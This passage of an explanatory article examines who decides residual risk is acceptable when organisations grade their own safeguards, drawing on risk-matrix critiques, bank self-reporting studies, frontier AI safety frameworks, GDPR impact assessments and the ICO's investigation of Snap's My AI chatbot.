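# Who decides that residual risk is acceptable when developers grade their own mitigations

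## What is residual risk, and what does accepting it involve?

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has put safeguards in place. Safeguards rarely remove a danger entirely, so someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. In data protection, medical devices and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), the organisation that wants to proceed usually estimates that risk itself, and often declares it acceptable too.

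### Hazard, risk and what remains

Product safety has the plainest definitions. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of that harm's likelihood and severity. Likelihood depends on the chance that something breaks, how much contact people have with the hazard, and whether they can avoid or limit the damage. The severity scale in OPSS's *Risk Lexicon* (2021), a glossary from the UK's product safety regulator, runs from injuries that first aid can treat to long-term damage or death.

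A mitigation, or safeguard, is a measure meant to make harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC prefer changes to the design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users, because built-in protection tends to keep working, while guards can fail and people can ignore instructions.

Inherent risk is the risk of an activity before the assessor counts the safeguards under assessment, which may already reflect other safeguards. EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026), a draft form from the European Data Protection Board, defines inherent risk to include the safeguards in the organisation's first plan, so only measures added later count towards the reduction. An organisation can therefore report a large or small improvement from the same safeguards, depending on which it treats as part of the original plan.

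Definitions of residual risk also differ in whether they include the assessor's judgement. ISO/IEC defines it as the risk that remains once the measures are in place, so it does not depend on anyone having estimated it correctly. The EDPB defines it as what is left after the organisation has added measures and assessed how far they help. Before launch, the assessor's figure is the only one available. That figure may also depend on safeguards that do not exist yet, so organisations using the template must record whether each measure is planned, partly in place or working in live use.

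The acceptance criterion sets how much residual risk is tolerable. ISO/IEC Guide 51 ties it to "the current values of society", treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, and defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under that definition, measuring a product's risk is not enough to show that it is safe, because someone must also judge how much risk people should tolerate. The guide advises writing "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", because readers tend to take "safety" as a promise that no risk is left.

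### A verdict that turns on one point

Suppose a company wants to combine patients' records from several hospitals into one database. It scores severity and likelihood from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and allows no residual risk above 10. A leak would be very harmful (severity 5) and, with the first design, fairly likely (likelihood 4), so the inherent risk is 20. The company then adds encryption and tighter access controls. If it judges that these cut the likelihood to 2, the residual risk is 10 and the project passes, but if it judges that they cut it only to 3, the residual risk is 15 and the project fails.

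The database is the same in both cases, and a one-point difference in the company's estimate of its own safeguard decides whether the project is accepted. With severity at 5, each point of likelihood changes the total by 5, so a doubtful case can't score between 10 and 15. Raising the limit from 10 to 15 would also have let the project through. But anyone who reads the company's policy can see a change in the limit, while the choice between a likelihood of 2 and 3 is part of a technical judgement about encryption that few people will re-examine.

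Scoring of this sort is ordinary practice. The EDPB notes describe likelihood times severity as the usual calculation, often on scales of two to five levels. The points on such a scale are ranks, so a likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2 but not necessarily twice as high. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that ranks can be compared but don't support arithmetic, so the choice between multiplying and adding has no mathematical basis. The car industry's functional safety standard, for example, adds its scores. The choice can change whether a risk is accepted. A risk with severity 5 and likelihood 2 scores 10 by multiplication, and a risk with severity 4 and likelihood 3 scores 12, so a limit of 10 accepts the first and rejects the second. By addition both score 7, so no limit could separate them.

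The scores can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper gives the example of a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every half year. On four-point scales, the car scores 6 (2 for impact times 3 for frequency) and the plane scores 4 (4 for impact times 1 for frequency). Yet the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car about 26. (Krisper gives 100 for the car, which looks like a slip; the correct figure strengthens the case.) Krisper also objects to how failure mode and effects analysis, a common engineering method, treats safeguards that improve detection. It multiplies in a third score for how easily someone can detect a fault, so better detection can sharply lower the total while the hazard stays the same.

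The best-known critique of these methods is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A risk matrix is a table that turns a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority level. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases under 10%. Where frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, the matrix can do worse than chance. The most damaging finding for self-grading is that the ratings need subjective interpretation, and two users may reach opposite ratings of the same risk. An honest and careful developer may therefore enter a 2 where a stricter assessor would enter a 3.

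A single limit on the product of severity and likelihood also can't rule out a harm for its severity alone. According to the EDPB notes, a very severe harm may be unacceptable however unlikely it is. Yet the patient database, with severity 5 and likelihood 2, passes with a score of exactly 10.

Cox concluded that people should use risk matrices with caution and explain the judgements inside them. Krisper would replace them with probability estimates in real units, such as litres or money. That would fix the arithmetic, but someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and Krisper grants that quantitative methods need an arbitrary threshold too.

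### Four tasks that are often run together

The database example contains four separate pieces of work, and one organisation can hold all of them or only some.

| Task | What it settles | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting the criterion | How much residual risk is tolerable | The limit of 10 |
| Estimating what remains | How much risk the safeguards leave | A likelihood of 2 or 3, so a score of 10 or 15 |
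| Accepting it | Whether the activity goes ahead with that risk | A manager approves the database |
| Checking or overruling | Whether the judgement was sound, and whether it stands | An outsider scores the likelihood again, or blocks the launch |

Formal standards separate some of these. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the international risk management standard for such products, defines risk estimation as assigning values to the probability and severity of harm, and risk evaluation as comparing the result with set criteria. Manufacturers who follow the standard must write down objective criteria, but it sets no acceptable level of risk, so they supply both the estimate and the criteria for judging it. OPSS uses "risk evaluation" more loosely, for the step that combines an assessment with policy considerations such as public perception and political concern. Acceptance is close to clerical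 under the ISO definition once the criteria exist, but involves further value judgments under the OPSS definition.

Accepting residual risk also commits the organisation to a course of action, which comparing two numbers does not. An organisation that completes the EDPB template must finish by deciding whether to abandon the plan, consult the data protection authority, proceed, or proceed on conditions. A responsible official, such as the chief executive, must formally approve the assessment.

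The order of the tasks also matters, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out about the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers choose for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but they must fix the criteria beforehand so that they cannot loosen them as a release approaches. They could still reach a convenient answer by skewing their estimate of the risk.

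In an external review, an outsider examines the developer's judgement and gives a non-binding opinion. External sign-off is a stronger check because the developer may not proceed without the outsider's approval.

### Controllers, manufacturers and AI developers

In data protection law, the controller is the organisation, such as a hospital, bank or government department, that decides why and how to process personal data. Before high-risk processing, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), in which it estimates the risk to the people whose data it will use.

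Under the ISO standard, the manufacturer of a medical device judges whether the residual risks are acceptable for a product going on sale. The manufacturer is the person or company responsible for designing or making a device that will carry its name, even if another firm does the work. A doctor and patient decide separately whether to use the device on that patient.

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Many have published a frontier safety framework, a document in which they state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

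The frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) includes an example from Meta, "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario where the model could help someone develop a biological weapon. A model that crosses a threshold will not necessarily cause harm, so someone must still decide whether the model with its safeguards is fit for release or for more training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies just named, notes that some people call the standard for this decision a "residual risk threshold". That standard is the acceptance criterion. The capability threshold is closer to a measure of inherent risk, because it concerns what the model could do without the extra safeguards.

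Developers have published much more about capabilities than about how much risk they will tolerate. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) explain that any two of a model's capability, the effectiveness of its safeguards and the tolerable level of risk determine the third. So a developer that names a capability level and the safeguards to go with it has also set a risk tolerance, though outsiders can hardly tell what it is. Campos and colleagues reported in February 2025 that no AI developer stated its tolerance explicitly. Their example of an explicit tolerance is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

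Risk estimates for frontier AI also rest on weaker evidence than those in older industries. Nuclear engineers can often start from records of how frequently components fail. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and that any numerical estimates often come from expert opinion. Developers also disagree about the baseline. Some compare a model with what was possible at a fixed past date, others with what rival models and existing tools already make possible. The Forum warns that the second baseline, which shifts as new models are released, allows "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows without any one of them crossing a threshold.

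### Why skill at estimating does not settle who should accept

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) argued that deciding on an acceptable risk means choosing between alternatives, and that the answer depends on which alternatives are being considered. They therefore rejected treating acceptance as the last step of a calculation, to be left to whoever calculates best. A score of 10 for the patient database may be reasonable if doctors would otherwise treat emergencies with no history at all. It looks much worse if the hospitals could get most of the benefit by requesting single records from one another. For this reason, they held that no single number can express acceptable risk for a society.

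The choice also depends on values, such as how much a faster diagnosis is worth against the exposure of someone's psychiatric history. Fischhoff and colleagues examined three ways of making such decisions (expert judgement, precedent and formal analysis) and concluded that none is value-free. Each favours particular interests and solutions, so they called the choice of method a political decision. They thought the most important step was often defining the problem, which includes deciding which options, consequences and uncertainties to consider. A developer that writes its own assessment makes those choices before it scores anything.

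Fischhoff and colleagues' argument somewhat complicates the division into four tasks. They doubted that anyone can fully separate facts from values, because people's values guide which facts they look for and how they interpret them. Someone who rates a likelihood as 2 instead of 3 may already be judging how cautious to be. Having one party estimate the risk and another accept it will therefore not keep the estimator's values out of the result. Fischhoff and colleagues still thought it worth trying to separate facts from values, because doing so makes disagreements much clearer.

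People exposed to residual risk differ in how much they benefit and whether they can refuse it. A patient with an implant faces its risks but also hopes for its benefits, and can usually refuse it. People whose records sit in a database may get little from it, and the victims of an attack planned with an AI model may never have used one. The developer earns the revenue in every case, which gives it a reason to judge the risk leniently. Even without that incentive, it would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who have not agreed to it.

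The developer knows the system best, having designed the safeguards, run the tests and seen the failures, which is a good reason to have it produce the risk estimate, or at least the evidence for it. An outsider who knows less could approve something dangerous or block something useful. But the developer's knowledge is a much weaker reason to let it set the criterion for acceptable risk, because someone can know how well the encryption works without knowing how much exposure patients ought to tolerate. Expertise is also limited on factual questions. Fischhoff and colleagues noted that even the best-informed experts may understand a new hazard incompletely, and that non-experts may know things the experts do not.

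The industry's stated position on how to set the criterion for acceptable risk is close to its critics'. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires public debate and suitable governance structures. Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set the risk tolerance through democratic processes, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. But a criterion set by outsiders constrains a developer only as far as the risk estimate is sound. Even if a regulator had imposed the limit of 10 on the patient database, the company could have passed by entering a 2.

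## Why might a developer underrate the risk it grades?

A company that grades a risk as 2 instead of 3 may sincerely believe that grade, but it also has a financial stake in the result and often a deadline. How strongly those pressures favour a low grade depends mainly on how much of any harm the company would have to pay for and how likely anyone is to catch the error later.

### The developer's share of the harm

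Suppose a launch is worth B to the developer and causes harm H with probability p, and the developer pays for a share s of that harm. The developer's expected cost is s × p × H, so it gains from launching whenever B is greater than s × p × H, which means whenever p is below B / (s × H).

Take a launch worth $100 million that could cause $10 billion of harm. A developer that pays 5% of the harm would lose $500 million in a disaster, so it gains from launching at any probability up to 20%. If it bore the whole cost, the limit would be 1%. Between 1% and 20%, the launch is profitable for the developer while its expected harm exceeds what the developer gains. (The 1% leaves out any benefit to users beyond what they pay. If that came to another $100 million, the right limit would be 2%.)

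A developer's share of the loss can be small partly because a company can't pay out more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The 5% share above would fit a developer with $500 million to lose.

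The same gap weakens the motive to add safeguards. In Shavell's model, the right amount of care x minimises x + p(x) × H, the cost of the care plus the harm still expected after it. A firm that pays only a share s of the harm in effect minimises x + p(x) × s × H instead, so it spends less on care. If a safeguard would cut the probability of disaster from 3% to 1%, it would reduce the expected harm by $200 million but the developer's own expected bill by only $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to spend more than $10 million on it. Shavell found the problem milder under negligence law, where a firm that has taken proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays whenever it causes harm. Shavell (2005) adds that minimum asset requirements reduce the number of people who take up a dangerous activity without being able to pay for the damage.

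Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a liability of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers would cover, but that many frontier AI startups plausibly could not. His figures come from mid-2025 and are out of date, at least for the leading startups. Even a rich company may escape part of the cost, because governments may pay for the emergency response, and a company that sells access to its model may recover its liability from customers. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the provider liable encourages safety investment directly but discourages it indirectly, because the provider can raise its access fees. Which effect is larger depends on the kind of costs that accidents bring.

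Trout, who favours compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI risks, came to doubt that inability to pay is the main problem. He guesses that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Many leaders in the industry believe that winning the race to build human-level AI will shape the future of humanity, so in the model they put a very high value on B. If the launch above were worth $1 billion instead of $100 million, a developer paying 5% of the harm would gain from launching even if disaster were certain.

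### What an honest grade costs

A developer that grades its own risk must also decide what to report. Suppose a rule forbids any launch with more than a 1% chance of disaster, and the developer privately puts the chance at 3%. If it reports 3%, it loses the launch. If it reports 1%, it gains $100 million but expects to pay $15 million towards the harm, leaving $85 million. With a 10% chance that someone later exposes the low grade, the penalty would have to exceed $850 million to make an honest report the better financial choice. If an honest grade led only to a delay, costing the developer $20 million on balance, a penalty of just over $200 million would be enough.

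Reporting a high risk also burdens a developer immediately, while the penalty for underrating it may never come. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes the same choice for a bank that must hold more capital when it reports more risk. A bank that understates its risk saves capital today and accepts the chance of a higher requirement later, when raising money may be easier.

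If developers respond to these incentives, their grades should cluster just below the limit. Lowering a grade further than necessary gains a developer nothing and is easier to spot. Projects that should score 12 would be graded 10, while those that should score 25 would mostly keep that grade. But honest developers could produce the same pattern by adding safeguards until a project passes and then stopping. To tell the two apart, an outsider would have to check whether projects that just passed go on to cause more harm than their grades implied.

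The model also predicts that developers with the most to lose from a high risk grade will underrate risk the most. Researchers can test this more cleanly by comparing graders who assess the same thing but have different amounts at stake.

### Low grades without bad faith

A developer can underrate a risk without lying, because several estimates are often defensible. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared the figures that nine large US banks gave for the same loans. The banks' estimates of the chance of default differed substantially, although only a few banks were consistently high or low. A developer that grades its own risk may be able to choose from a similar range. If three reasonable methods put the chance of disaster at 0.8%, 2% and 4%, and the limit is 1%, the developer has an obvious reason to find the first method persuasive.

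Developers may also overrate their own safeguards. They design a safeguard against the attacks they have thought of, and their estimate of the remaining risk will tend to leave out the others. Trout adds that founders of technology startups tend to be more optimistic and overconfident than other people, partly because venture capital rewards risky bets on fast growth. Deadlines can also lead developers to underrate risk, since a team short of time may drop a test that would have found a problem. Trout cites press reports that leading AI companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release.

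Competition can produce a low grade even when developers are unbiased on average. Suppose five developers are deciding whether to launch similar models, each with a true 3% chance of causing disaster, and each developer will launch if it estimates that chance at 1% or less. If each has a 10% chance of underestimating the risk by that much, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one launches is 41%. The developer that launches first is likely to be the one that most underestimated the danger. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize. Trout notes that a similar problem would arise even if every developer wanted only to benefit humanity. Real developers also watch one another, and some frontier safety frameworks contain clauses about what rivals do.

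Penalties for false reporting do little to prevent these errors, because a developer that believes its own estimate doesn't expect to be penalised. An assessor without a stake in the launch is less likely to make some of them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for third-party assessment on the grounds that judgements of risk are more trustworthy when the assessor has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

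### When banks grade their own risk

Banking provides unusually good evidence on self-grading because researchers can later compare a bank's risk estimate with what happened. Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholder funding that absorbs losses, and they let many large banks use their own models to calculate how much they need. Capital is costly to raise, so a lower risk estimate saves the bank money.

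*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies a reform that reached Germany in 2007. Forty-five banks began moving their loans, one portfolio at a time, to a system in which a bank's estimate of a borrower's chance of default determined how much capital the bank needed. While a portfolio waited for approval, the bank still made these estimates, but they did not affect its capital requirement. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its chance of default, but only one would gain from a low estimate.

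The estimates that determined capital were 22% to 29% lower, even though actual losses on the loans with those estimates were similar or higher. Correcting a typical estimate for that gap would raise the capital required for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

Banks underestimated defaults most on the loans that looked safest, where, under the capital formula, a small cut in the estimated chance of default reduces required capital the most. In the safest-looking quarter, banks reported an average default chance of 0.06%, but 0.53% of the loans defaulted, about nine times as many. In the riskiest quarter, defaults were only 1.2 times the estimate. Banks with less capital also gave lower estimates for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have required €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76% for the unsecured part of these loans.

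It's less certain that the banks knew they were underestimating risk. Behn and colleagues think they did, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans to which they had assigned lower risk. But the researchers had to infer interest rates from repayment patterns and could do so for only a small part of their sample. They also could not rule out a version of the winner's curse, in which the most optimistic bank wins the borrower and its estimate is the one recorded, although the interest rates suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Supervisors had approved each model before the bank could use it, but the underestimates were concentrated in loans issued after the reform, for which supervisors had no older figure for comparison.

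Begley and colleagues tested whether banks' trading losses exceeded the banks' own estimates more often when the banks were short of capital. A bank reports a "value at risk", a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. If that estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter, however much risk the bank takes. The study used 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks between 2002 and 2013.

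When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), its losses exceeded its own risk estimate 1.17 more times in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54 per quarter. The calculation allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit every bank at once. Under some simplifying assumptions, it implies that such a bank understated its risk by about 20%. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same fall in capital went with 4.35 more such losses.

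A possible innocent explanation is that some banks' models failed in the financial crisis just as those banks lost capital. To test this, Begley and colleagues used a rule that brings extra scrutiny once a bank has exceeded its figure five times in a year. A bank already on course for that scrutiny has less to lose from another breach. These banks averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks that could still expect to avoid the scrutiny. But the first group contains only 24 observations, and a bank with many recent breaches may simply have a poor model, so this test is weaker evidence than the main result.

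Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found the same tendency among banks that lent on the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans. Results from three different study designs now give good support, at least in banking, to the prediction that graders with more at stake underrate risk more. The studies provide less evidence on whether grades cluster below a limit, because capital requirements mostly rise gradually with estimated risk and have no single pass mark.

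### Where the comparison with banks weakens

Bank losses recur, so people can count them. Behn and colleagues had nearly 238,000 observations of loans under the new system, and a trading desk produces a new result every working day. But supervisors who examined one model at a time had much less data and did not correct the problem.

Catastrophes provide almost no record against which to check a developer's risk estimate. Suppose a developer reports a 1% chance of disaster per launch when the true figure is 3%. Ten launches would pass without a disaster 90% of the time at 1% and 74% of the time at 3%, so a clean record would barely distinguish the two. An observer would need about 99 launches without a disaster to reject the 3% figure at the usual 5% level, and by then the developer would have replaced its AI model many times. In the reporting model, the chance of detecting the understatement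 is therefore close to zero if detection depends on waiting for the harm. Outsiders can still check parts of the estimate, for example by counting how often testers get past a safeguard.

This makes underrating more tempting for a developer facing catastrophic risk than for a bank, but it doesn't show how large the error would be. The figure of 22% to 29% comes from many modest estimates that each saved a little capital. A frontier launch is a single conspicuous decision that more people inside the company may examine.

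Frequent, visible failures are closer to the banking case. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, and Trout expects competition to push developers to fix such faults. He sees no comparable reward for reducing the risk of a rare catastrophe, because a company can gain little from preventing something its customers have never experienced.

### Pressures towards candour

Liability discourages underrating to the extent that the developer expects to pay. In the first example, raising the developer's share of the harm from 5% to 50% would lower the highest risk at which launching is profitable from 20% to 2%. But it would not correct the estimate of a developer that sincerely believes the risk is 0.5%.

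If whistleblowers raise the chance of detecting an understated risk grade from 10% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the understatement falls from $850 million to $170 million. Whistleblowing works best when someone inside the company disagreed with the grade and was overruled, because a team that shares the same optimism has nothing to report.

Concern for reputation can encourage a developer to disclose risk or to understate it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may gain standing by accepting credible outside scrutiny and showing how they respond to the weaknesses it finds. But the public can reward candour only if it can recognise it, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that published information rarely reveals whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. A developer that reports a serious weakness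 may therefore look worse than a rival that has the same weakness but doesn't report it.

Companies also share a reputation. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, US operators realised that one careless company could ruin them all, and set up a body to inspect one another's plants. Trout regards this as unusually effective self-regulation that nonetheless relied on a government regulator that could revoke licences. The same concern also led to secrecy. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and damaging details began to emerge, other nuclear companies pressed for a settlement to avoid further publicity.

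### Reasons to overrate

Some graders err on the side of caution. From 2002 to 2006, losses at the banks studied by Begley and colleagues exceeded the reported figures only 0.09 times a quarter, about a seventh of what accurate figures would produce. Calm markets may explain part of this, but the researchers suggest that banks also overstated their risk to avoid extra scrutiny. In the German data, the best-capitalised banks overestimated defaults. Both results fit the reporting model, in which overstating risk is the better choice when it costs little and understating it could be expensive. Fear of fines might have the same effect on data protection controllers.

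An AI developer may also have commercial reasons to overstate risk. Calling a model dangerous advertises how capable it is, and an established company might stress the technology's danger to win support for rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The German reform shows how costly rules can favour large firms. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study adopted the new system, largely because compliance was expensive, and those banks increased their lending by about 9% relative to the rest. But they benefited from low risk estimates, so the case doesn't show that anyone exaggerated a risk to get such rules. Trout also cites a 2023 report in *Time* that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU's AI law, which is hard to reconcile with a simple plan to burden competitors.

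These commercial motives mostly concern inherent risk, while the decision to launch depends on residual risk. A developer can therefore describe its model as extremely dangerous and still grade the release as safe if it claims its safeguards are very effective. If both motives are at work, the developer's estimate of how much its safeguards reduce risk deserves the most distrust.

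## Who accepts residual risk under data protection law?

Under European data protection law, the controller normally accepts the residual risk itself, and its own assessment of its safeguards determines whether an outsider examines that decision beforehand. If the controller concludes that its safeguards have reduced a high risk enough, it may start the project without consulting the data protection authority. If it concludes that the risk is still high, it must consult the authority first, and the authority can forbid the project.

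### When a DPIA is due

The rules are in Articles 35 and 36 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). The regulation has applied across the EU since May 2018, and the UK kept both articles in its own version of the law. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) wherever processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms.

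Some projects always need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA): automated profiling that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about people, large-scale use of sensitive data such as health or criminal records, and large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of other projects that need one. For the rest, the controller must judge for itself whether a high risk is likely. In its *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017), known as WP248, the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, gives nine warning signs, such as combining datasets or using the data of vulnerable people. It advises controllers to do a DPIA when in doubt.

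A DPIA must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and set out the measures planned to address those risks. Article 35 does not prescribe a scale for the risks or a level at which they become acceptable.

A controller that has a data protection officer must ask for that officer's advice. The officer is an expert in data protection law who monitors compliance and must be able to work independently, even if the controller employs them. The Article 29 Working Party expects the controller to record both the advice and its own decision, and suggests that the officer help evaluate whether the residual risk is acceptable. But the officer has no veto. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use. It can overrule them too if it records its reasons, and it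 doesn't have to publish any of this.

### Two readings of Article 36

Article 36(1) requires a controller to consult the authority when its DPIA shows that a project would pose a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller" to reduce that risk. Read literally, this refers to inherent risk, so a controller whose project would be high-risk without safeguards would have to consult the authority however good its safeguards were. Since controllers need a DPIA only where a high risk is likely, most compulsory DPIAs would lead to consultation.

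The GDPR's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles, suggest the opposite. Recital 84 calls for consultation where the controller cannot mitigate a high risk with measures that are appropriate given the available technology and the cost. Recital 94 repeats the phrase about the absence of safeguards but adds the condition that the controller believes it cannot reduce the risk "by reasonable means".

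Regulators have followed the recitals. In the Article 29 Working Party's example of personal data on laptops, the controller can proceed without consulting the regulator if it considers that encryption, access controls and backups have reduced the risk sufficiently. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Prior Consultation*, repeats the wording of Article 36 and then explains that "in practical terms" the duty applies when high residual risks remain. Greece's authority, the HDPA, wants controllers that consult it to explain why they cannot reduce the risk and why they need to go ahead anyway.

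In the earlier example of the patient database, the inherent risk was 20 against a limit of 10. If the company treats any score above 10 as high, the literal reading requires it to consult the authority whether it rates the remaining likelihood at 2 or 3. Under the residual reading, it must do so only if the rating is 3.

There is a good practical case for the residual reading. Hospitals, banks and councils do a great deal of processing that would be dangerous without safeguards but is routine with them, and authorities could not examine it all in advance. The drawback is that authorities see only the projects whose controllers admit to a problem. A controller that overrates its encryption, whether by mistake or deliberately, does not come to the authority's attention by this route.

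The Working Party sets some limits on what a controller can plausibly call a low risk. It treats a residual risk as unacceptably high if people could suffer serious or irreversible consequences that they may not overcome, such as a threat to their life, or if it seems obvious that the harm will happen, as when a well-known security flaw hasn't been fixed. An authority can compare a controller's generous grade with these examples, but only once it has seen the DPIA.

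### What happens when a controller consults

The controller sends the authority its DPIA with details of the purposes, the safeguards and who is responsible for what. If the authority thinks the processing would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can take six more weeks for a complex case if it tells the controller within a month of receiving the request, and it can pause these periods while it waits for information it has requested. It may also use any of its enforcement powers, up to a ban on the processing. Under Recital 94, the authority can still intervene after missing a deadline, so its silence does not mean it has approved the processing.

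In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office decides within ten days whether a data protection impact assessment qualifies for consultation. It then also considers risks that the controller didn't list, and may tell the controller to proceed, advise further safeguards, issue a formal warning, or limit or ban the processing. A controller can appeal to a tribunal against a limit or ban, but can challenge a warning only through judicial review.

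The authority must decide whether the processing would infringe the GDPR, which is a different question from whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The Working Party notes that the authority needs to give written advice only if it thinks the processing breaks the law. The two questions overlap, however, because Article 36 gives insufficient mitigation as an example of a likely infringement, and because the law requires processing to be proportionate. When the ICO tells a controller that it has dealt with the risks sufficiently and may go ahead, the ICO comes close to accepting the risk alongside the controller.

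Consultation is stronger than external review because the authority can block the project, but weaker than external sign-off because the controller does not generally have to wait for approval. The one exception is Article 36(5), which lets EU states require prior authorisation for tasks in the public interest, including social protection and public health.

A controller that fails to consult when the law requires it, or whose DPIA is missing or defective, can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On the residual reading, a controller is most exposed to a penalty for not consulting if its own DPIA records a high residual risk. If it records "medium" instead, it mainly risks being accused of a poor assessment. Recording "high" can delay the processing by 14 weeks or more and lead to a ban, which creates the kind of incentive that led banks to underrate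 their risks.

### The controller's choices in the EDPB template

In the EDPB's 2026 template, the controller describes its own method, including its scales and its "risk acceptance levels". It rates each inherent risk and states whether that risk is acceptable. After adding measures, it rates the residual risk and states whether that is acceptable.

The controller then records one of the four decisions described earlier. It ticks "approved" if the residual risks are acceptable and no national law requires consultation or authorisation. It ticks "consultation" if it cannot reduce the risks to an acceptable level and "does not wish to abandon the processing", or if national law obliges it to consult. "Conditionally approved" means that processing may proceed once the controller has met conditions that the controller itself writes into the form. The field for justifying the decision is optional.

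The EDPB template also has no place to record the risk a project would pose with no safeguards at all, which is the figure the literal reading of Article 36(1) depends on. The template's inherent risk rating already assumes the safeguards in the first plan, so an authority could not find that figure in the completed form.

The EDPB adopted this version of the template on 10 March 2026 as a draft for public consultation, which ran until 9 June. There appeared to be no final version by early December 2026. National authorities are to adopt the final version either as their only template or as a master that their own templates must be compatible with. Controllers don't have to use the template, according to the EDPB's announcement, *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

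That could change under the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission proposal to amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EDPB would have to draw up EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, and a common template and methodology. The Commission would then review and adopt them (Matheson, *EDPB adopts common DPIA template*). Governments were still commenting on a compromise text in June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text*, 2026), and in July the digital rights group EDRi still treated the GDPR changes as proposals (*Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article*, 2026). The DPIA changes concern Article 35 and appear to leave the consultation test in Article 36 unchanged. A common methodology might restrict a controller's choice of scales, but the controller would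 still enter the ratings.

### Snap's My AI

An authority can also demand a DPIA after launch, as the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did with Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Snap released its chatbot My AI to paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and to all UK users on 19 April. My AI runs on OpenAI's models, and Snap sends OpenAI each query with some of the user's earlier messages, an age band and, with the user's permission, a city. When a query suggests the user wants to buy something, Snap also sends it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) records that about 35.5% of My AI's daily UK users between 1 March and 18 April were aged 13 to 17.

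Snap's first DPIA is dated 24 February, three days before the launch. Revised versions followed on 13 April, 19 May and 26 May. In all four, Snap rated the added risk to teenagers as "probable", "significant" and "high" overall. It also rated the residual risk as "high" and marked it "accepted". Snap did not consult the ICO before launching.

Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place on 20 April, the day after the full launch. When the ICO asked for the DPIA, Snap declined to share what it called a "live document". The ICO formally demanded every version on 19 May, received unredacted copies on 5 June and told Snap on 23 June that it was under investigation. On 6 October it issued a preliminary enforcement notice, with provisional findings that Snap could contest. The ICO's announcement, *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against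 Snap* (2023), described a "worrying failure" to identify and assess the privacy risks to children and other users.

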